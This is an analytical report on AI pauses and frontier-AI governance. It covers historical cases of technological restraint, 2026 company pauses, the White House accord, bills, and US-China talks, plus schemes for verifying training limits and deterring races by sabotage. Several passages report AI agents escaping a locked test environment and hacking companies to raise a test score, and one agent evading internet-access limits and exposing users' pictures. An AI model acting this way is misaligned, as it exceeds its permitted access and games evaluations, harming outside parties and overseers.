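Heninger was replying to people who think a long ban on advanced AI would require something much worse than a strict regulator. Matthew Barnett's *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023) gave the fullest version of their argument. Barnett saw a 10 to 50 per cent chance that societies would delay advanced AI by more than ten years with no fixed end date. A temporary pause might continue, as when Germany suspended some of its reactors for three months in 2011 and later abandoned nuclear power.

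But Barnett doubted that governments could sustain such a ban for more than a few decades without a global police state. A country that broke it could become enormously rich, and states have failed to eliminate even tax havens, which offer much smaller rewards. The ban would also become harder to enforce every year. Barnett estimated that training a human-level AI might eventually take only as much computing as about $1 million bought in 2023. The price of computing has halved every two to three years, so a ban that made hardware 11 times as expensive would delay such an AI by at most about ten years.

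Better software would shorten the delay further. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing needed for a given result in image recognition halved about every nine months. If both trends continued, an elevenfold increase in price would cause a delay of only about two years. To stop software from improving, governments would have to police research papers and private experiments, which most people regard as free speech.

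In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Nora Belrose opposed a pause in AI development on two grounds. She thought governments would probably fail to agree on a worldwide pause, and that if they did agree, the chance of tyranny would be roughly 30 to 40 per cent. She put the chance of a catastrophe from AI that its makers cannot control at only 1 to 2 per cent. On those numbers, even a pause that eliminated this risk would be worthwhile only if such a catastrophe were at least 15 times as bad as tyranny. For someone who puts the risk at 20 per cent, the catastrophe would have to be only 1.5 to 2 times as bad.

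Belrose's estimate of the risk of tyranny depends on her belief that a successful pause would very likely need a global government. A critic commenting on her essay answered that states had mostly contained nuclear weapons without one, and that an ordinary treaty with inspections is quite different from a new world body with its own army. Belrose agreed that such a treaty was possible but thought it unlikely to be enough.

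Heninger expected software to improve much more slowly during a ban, because money and talent would move to other fields. He also noted that only one or a few companies in the world can do the most advanced work at several stages of making AI chips, so regulators have few places to watch. Both points are stronger for the first decade or two than later. If computing keeps getting cheaper, today's key factories will eventually matter less, and small groups with a few machines will be the problem, much as in Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb.

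Barnett and Heninger disagree less than they seem to. Barnett accepted that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for decades, and Heninger did not claim to know how to hold it back for a thousand years. Heninger replied that a police state would also have trouble holding AI back that long. Any institution survives only if each generation persuades the next that it is worth keeping, and people may be no more willing to keep a police state than a regulator.

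### What fifty years can and cannot tell us

Most of the pauses in these studies have lasted about 50 years or less, mainly because they began in the 1960s and 1970s. Suppose a ban has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year. It then has a 61 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, a 37 per cent chance of lasting a century, and almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. So we would expect a few bans to have survived half a century even if all of them will eventually collapse.

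Older examples are less encouraging than they look. Maas lists Japan's restrictions on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns, which he says lasted 250 years. Historians dispute how complete the restrictions were. The shoguns also ruled without elections, and for most of that time Japan faced no serious foreign enemy. When Western warships arrived in the 1850s, Japan began to rearm.

Secret violations make the record of restraint look better than it is. A list of successes compiled in 1975 could have included biological weapons and wrongly counted the Soviet Union among the countries keeping their promise. Some entries on today's lists may be equally wrong. The forgotten cases that Maas worries about bias the record in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

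A sceptic in the discussion of Belrose's essay asked for one example from the last 150 years of a technology that was powerful, quickly profitable or militarily useful, and that the world had effectively banned. The examples given in reply were CFCs and human cloning. CFCs are a fair example, though their replacements did the same job. Cloning is a weaker one, because hardly anyone stands to gain much from a cloned child and the UN declaration against it is not binding.

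### What lasting restraint has in common

In most cases where restraint lasted longer, the people who could have gone ahead had little to gain. Either the benefits would have gone to the public, as with clean air from nuclear power, or an alternative worked nearly as well. In several cases the decision belonged to a regulator or an ethics board that could only lose by approving the technology. Restraint was also easier to maintain when outsiders could see violations. Nobody can build a power station in secret, but the Soviet Union used vaccine factories to hide a biological weapons industry.

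Timing also seems to matter. Scientists held back on geoengineering and mirror life before any industry depended on them. A taboo at this stage can be strong but still collapse quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold in two years, according to AI Impacts. Governments and companies have still not deployed geoengineering.

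Public fear is a less reliable guide to which technologies are held back. It helped stop reactors in Germany and Italy, but not in France. Fertilizing human eggs in a laboratory also horrified many people, and in 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund the work. Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe continued with private money, and the first baby conceived this way was born in 1978. Unlike most of the technologies on these lists, theirs had customers who badly wanted to use it themselves.

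That example also shows why the pattern is weak evidence. Researchers went looking for cases of restraint, so they can say what those cases share but not how often technologies with the same features went ahead anyway. A fair test would start with every technology that alarmed people at some date, such as 1970, and follow them all. Maas and AI Impacts have not done this. Researchers have also studied few cases closely, and the features tend to occur together. Reactors, for instance, are visible, frightening and expensive, so nobody can tell which of these mattered most.

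Both Maas and AI Impacts see reasons to doubt that the pattern will extend to AI. Maas notes that technologies which states abandoned on their own often took long and uncertain effort to become useful, while AI earns money at every stage. A critic of Heninger similarly argued that a company can train an AI system and start selling it within a year, much sooner than a reactor could earn anything. AI Impacts adds that the harm from most past technologies grew with how much people built. A country that builds a tenth as many reactors has roughly a tenth of the waste and accidents. If a single AI system could cause a global disaster, stopping nine developers out of ten might achieve very little.

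## Observed conduct of AI companies and governments

Companies and governments are now deciding whether to slow down frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time. These models already earn their developers a great deal of money, and the heads of the leading companies admit that they are in a race. Their calls for restraint are weak evidence that they intend to slow down, because a company with no such intention could make the same calls. Giving up something they would otherwise have kept is better evidence.

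### What the companies said

In June 2026, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. AI was already writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and they worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor. They thought the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development, and expected Anthropic to do so if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. They argued that a pause by Anthropic alone would mostly change which company led. In the terms of the two-player game, Anthropic was describing a trust dilemma.

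A few days later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, proposed in a post an international body that could slow development when needed. The post also listed building "an automated AI researcher" among OpenAI's goals. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* called the combination awkward.

On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier" (thezvi, 2026, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). They wanted to be able to slow down if it ever became necessary, but did not yet ask anyone to do so (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

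When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, it had 1,134 signatories, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. It had 1,324 when Willison (2026) wrote about it a few days later. According to a count that thezvi quotes, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google DeepMind's had signed. Most of them risked little by signing, because their bosses approved. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

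In early September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026). On 12 September Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, made the most detailed call so far. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked other companies' computers without being asked to. He feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

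1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian states.

Anthropic committed to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same, Elon Musk of xAI wrote of Anthropic's CEO that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* raised the question of whether competition law would allow the second step. Altman thought OpenAI could work on safety without waiting for an exemption.

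### What the companies gave up

Since August several companies have also accepted real costs:

| Company | What it did in 2026 | What it gave up | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | August: paused some training and put its largest planned run on hold | At least two weeks | A hacking incident and signs that its next model might be dangerous |
| OpenAI | September: paused its strongest model and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | A release planned for October | More incidents and poor test results |
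| Moonshot | October: removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro | 9.5 points on a hacking test | Concern about misuse |
| Anthropic | November: announced a delay to its next model and a pause in releases | At least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI's first pause followed the attack that alarmed Amodei, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a locked test environment and broke into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a better score on a security test. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company moved resources to safety. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* added that early tests suggested the company's next model could reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in OpenAI's safety policy. This voluntary policy therefore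 seems to have had some influence on the company's actions.

In September OpenAI paused the training and testing of its strongest model. 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), which draws on TechCrunch, describes one incident in which an agent got round limits on its internet access, used a public chatbot and exposed users' pictures. OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported had fallen short in tests of alignment (how reliably an AI system does what its developers intend). Moveable Feed's *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) called the decision one of the clearest recent cases of a company slowing down because it couldn't trust a model's behaviour. A successor came out in November, so customers waited only about a month longer.

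A company whose models break into other people's computers also has selfish reasons to stop, including lawsuits, lost customers and the threat of a government order. OpenAI may have paused mainly out of self-interest, as a carmaker might when it issues a recall, rather than for the common good. The pauses also came late. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the hacking began.

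Moonshot, a Chinese company, publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so anyone can download them and remove safeguards added later. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is a more lasting safeguard. The Next Web reported in October that doing so lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. The previous model had scored 33, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement. The sacrifice was small, but no treaty required it, and American executives often expect Chinese companies to race regardless.

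Anthropic's delay of its next model's main training is the best candidate for restraint against a company's own interest. It moved the start from November to January and may extend the delay. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. Amodei called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks would be half its lead. But better security also protects Anthropic's most valuable property from theft, and its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what investors thought, however.

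Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop later ones, though it exempts safety research. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 90 days and does no other AI development while it waits. A 14-day wait would stretch the cycle to 104 days and slow progress by about 13 per cent, while 60 to 90 days would slow it by 40 to 50 per cent. The real effect would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its previous model.

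Keeping a model away from the public does not stop the race. The AI researcher Jeremy Howard, whom Willison quoted in June, accused Anthropic of using its best model to advance the frontier while denying that use to others. He proposed that the leading company instead give everyone its best model but not use it for frontier research itself. That wouldn't stop the race either, because a rival could use the model to overtake the leader. A model kept inside a company can also do harm there. OpenAI acknowledged in August that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with the models' abilities, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported.

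### Whether rivals followed

Amodei argues that a company can start a "race to the top", in which competition spreads good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices had attracted them. After a few recruits did so, he says, those companies became much more interested in adopting the practices. This would be a true incentive, since companies don't have to copy Anthropic but may lose talented people if they don't.

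OpenAI's quick promise to admit outside evaluators fits this account. But recruits can reward only practices they can see, and a company will copy a practice only if it values the recruits it attracts more than what it gives up. Longer delays are a harder test of the account. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), although Hassabis had backed Amodei's call.

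Competition can also weaken companies' safety promises. In 2023 Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous models, and other leading companies wrote similar policies. Anthropic also promised to define each level of danger before its models reached the level below. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having done so in the promised detail. Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had replaced that rule. Frontier Voices' *Competition* reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's core pledge, a limit on which models it would train. Rivals have little reason to rely on a company's promise if the company can rewrite it whenever it becomes hard to keep.

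### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules because they would benefit from the protection. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) points out that large firms already have the lawyers and security staff a certification system would require, while start-ups would find it much harder to comply. Brivael Le Pogam, a founder of the AI video company Argil, complained that Amodei wrote pages about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who would hold the off switch. Donald Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* recalls that the economist George Stigler argued decades ago that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

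Amodei replied that well-designed rules could limit the power of the frontier companies while still allowing models with public weights. According to Fortune (2026), he supports a body like FINRA, through which the American brokerage industry regulates itself under government supervision. Such a body wouldn't entirely answer the critics, because the industry would help run it.

A selfish motive also doesn't prove that a danger is unreal. DuPont expected to profit from limits on CFCs that bound its competitors, and the ozone treaty still worked. A better test is whether a rule would burden the companies that ask for it. The 60-to-90-day wait would apply first to whoever had the best model, which at the time was probably Anthropic or a close rival. An expensive licence for every developer would burden small ones most.

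### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. They promised four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave, and keep them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that makes sure those controls work.
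3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the company's board, which receives the reports and sees that the company fixes any problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to improve their standards and accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text printed in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Trump called the promises morally binding, but Infosecurity Magazine noted that they create no new legal duties. There is no penalty for breaking them. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility.

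Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord provides for neither a common auditor nor a standard test, so each company may choose its own auditor and methods. The auditors report to the board of the company they are checking, whereas the guards in Ostrom's lasting institutions answered to the people who would suffer if somebody cheated. Audits could still catch some of the failures behind that summer's hacking, but in Gan's model they would not slow the labs.

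### An order and three bills

The US government has also used export controls, a much stronger instrument. On 12 June the Commerce Department used these controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it allowed back on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of another model at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) nevertheless treats the result as licensing in practice.

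The order against Anthropic was coercive, since the company could not lawfully refuse. It lasted 19 days and affected one company, so it was far from pervasive. Accountability is the greater worry. American export-control law exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules for court review of government agencies. In early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders could not tell what a company had to do to avoid a similar order.

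Three proposals in Congress would put the power to block dangerous models into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations, and none would override stronger state laws. None had passed by 4 December, when Transformer described them in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

| Proposal | What sets it apart | Place on the range |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Evaluation, with a ban in reserve |
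| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Approval needed before an advanced model's release | Licensing, backed by law |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, liability for harm to outsiders, and possible limits on the speed of progress | Liability, inspection and bans together |

All three would be more coercive than the accord, but any of them could be further from authoritarian control than the June order. Congress would have to debate the criteria in public and could repeal them, and a law could give companies a right of appeal. The SAFE AI Act is closest to Amodei's proposal, which combines risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and broader pacing. The Act would also give officials the most knowledge of the strongest systems, and therefore the most opportunity to misuse them.

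According to Frontier Voices, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in February after the company refused to let the military use its AI without restrictions on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. Sam Altman told OpenAI staff that their company had the same limits, then reached a deal with the Pentagon that week. One company's refusal is a weak check on the state if a rival will take the contract. Courts, legislators and evaluators who don't depend on government contracts would be stronger checks, and would also make it harder for a small group to use AI to seize power.

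### The United States and China

At a summit in September, Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed to hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting by November, and to open a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other.

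The channel lets the two countries share information, but it doesn't commit either to slow down. It could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, and shared reports of accidents might convince both that the danger is real. Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins" and, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns. China's Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Alberto concluded in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that a slowdown would not happen.

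Amodei's plan gives China some reason for suspicion because he wants the United States to keep its export controls on chips while asking China to cooperate. In his January essay, he saw no way to persuade authoritarian states to stop, but he now suggests several levels of agreement, described in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would limit how fast AI improves itself. He argues that a country loses little of its strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast".

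The New Indian Express describes a model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute in which the leading country may pause while the country behind it races to catch up. In the model, the follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting its supply of chips doesn't have the same effect. If this is right, evidence about accidents might do more to produce an agreement than export controls. But the follower would have to believe the evidence, and a government that suspects a trick may dismiss a true warning.

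### How countries could check a limit on training

Treaties are safest when they limit things the parties can see. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where other countries could detect them, but allowed tests underground. Amodei compares a speed limit on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering everyday questions.

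Most schemes therefore start with the chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips or more, and only a few companies can make them. A hundred thousand such chips use over 100 megawatts of electricity, as much as a small city. Inspectors could proceed in four steps:

1. Count the chips as they leave the factory and record who owns them.
2. Look for large data centres in satellite images and electricity records.
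3. Visit the data centres and compare the chips with the register.
4. Check what the chips have been doing.

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a method for the last step. Each chip would occasionally save a kind of fingerprint of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would repeat small parts of the run to see whether the results matched the fingerprints.

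Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If a country used 1 per cent of its registered chips for a banned run, and each of those chips held evidence of it, a random sample of 300 would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Inspectors would find nothing if the country used chips missing from the register. A treaty would therefore need a good record of the chips that companies had already bought, including smuggled ones.

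Training is also hard to distinguish from ordinary use. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training OpenAI paused in August, a model spends much of its time attempting problems, which uses chips in much the same way as serving customers. A fixed limit on computing would also restrict training less as software improved.

Governments could instead limit AI's abilities directly. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a cap on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, to be raised as confidence in safety grew. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as one possible measure. But Pachocki admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning. 凤凰网 noted that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they came from its private code. The proposal did not explain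 how anyone would enforce the cap.

Evaluators inside AI companies could see things that satellite images and chip records don't show. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place in banks. METR, which began this work at Anthropic in the autumn, reported in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative before the report was published, because that evidence could have helped other developers go faster. American and Soviet negotiators faced the same conflict between inspection and secrecy in 1946.

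Monitoring data centres would be much less intrusive than Bostrom's freedom tag, because hardly anyone owns thousands of AI chips. Ordinary people could keep their phones and computers private. But data centres handle private conversations, company secrets and military work, so the rules would have to restrict what inspectors could copy or read. A temporary limit on chips could provide more time without much loss of liberty, but a permanent one could become steadily more oppressive, for the reasons Barnett gave against a long AI ban.

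Favaro and Clark point out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that anyone who secretly kept training during a pause could take the lead. A pause would also need rules about what starts it, what ends it and who decides. The countries that limited nuclear missiles took decades to develop inspections and to build enough trust to use them.

### Deterring a race by threatening sabotage

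Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang suggested in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states could restrain each other without first building trust. If one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with spying, move to secret or open cyberattacks, and eventually bomb data centres. The threat of sabotage would deter every state from trying, much as the threat of retaliation deters nuclear attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, and think it already describes the great powers' position.

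The threat of sabotage is a form of coercion that requires neither a world government nor states' consent to inspections. But if a project would cost 20, bring 100 if it succeeded, and be certain to succeed when left alone, it would be worth starting unless sabotage had at least an 80 per cent chance of stopping it. A state that expected dominance or survival to depend on the project would value it much more highly and be even harder to deter.

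The rivals must also be willing to attack. If retaliation for a strike would do them 30 units of harm, and losing the race would do them 100, even a strike that was sure to work would make sense only once the project had more than a 30 per cent chance of success. They might therefore hesitate early in the project. By the time they were sure of the danger, the developer might have copied the model to many places, or the model might be able to help defend itself.

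States would also need to agree roughly on what would provoke an attack. A missile launch is a definite event, but AI's role in its own development grows gradually, and Anthropic and OpenAI already use AI for much of their work. A government that misread a rival's progress could start a war between nuclear powers over a model that was not dangerous. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend making the steps of escalation clear and putting data centres far from cities. Distance from cities would reduce the deaths from an attack but not the risk of retaliation.

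The attacks on Iraqi and Iranian nuclear sites led to more secrecy, which is another reason for doubt. A state that expected attacks on its data centres would have reason to hide or bury them and keep foreign inspectors out. The threat of sabotage could therefore make a verified agreement harder to reach. It might instead persuade governments to negotiate, as fear of nuclear war sometimes did, but they would have to reach a deal before anyone carried out the threat.
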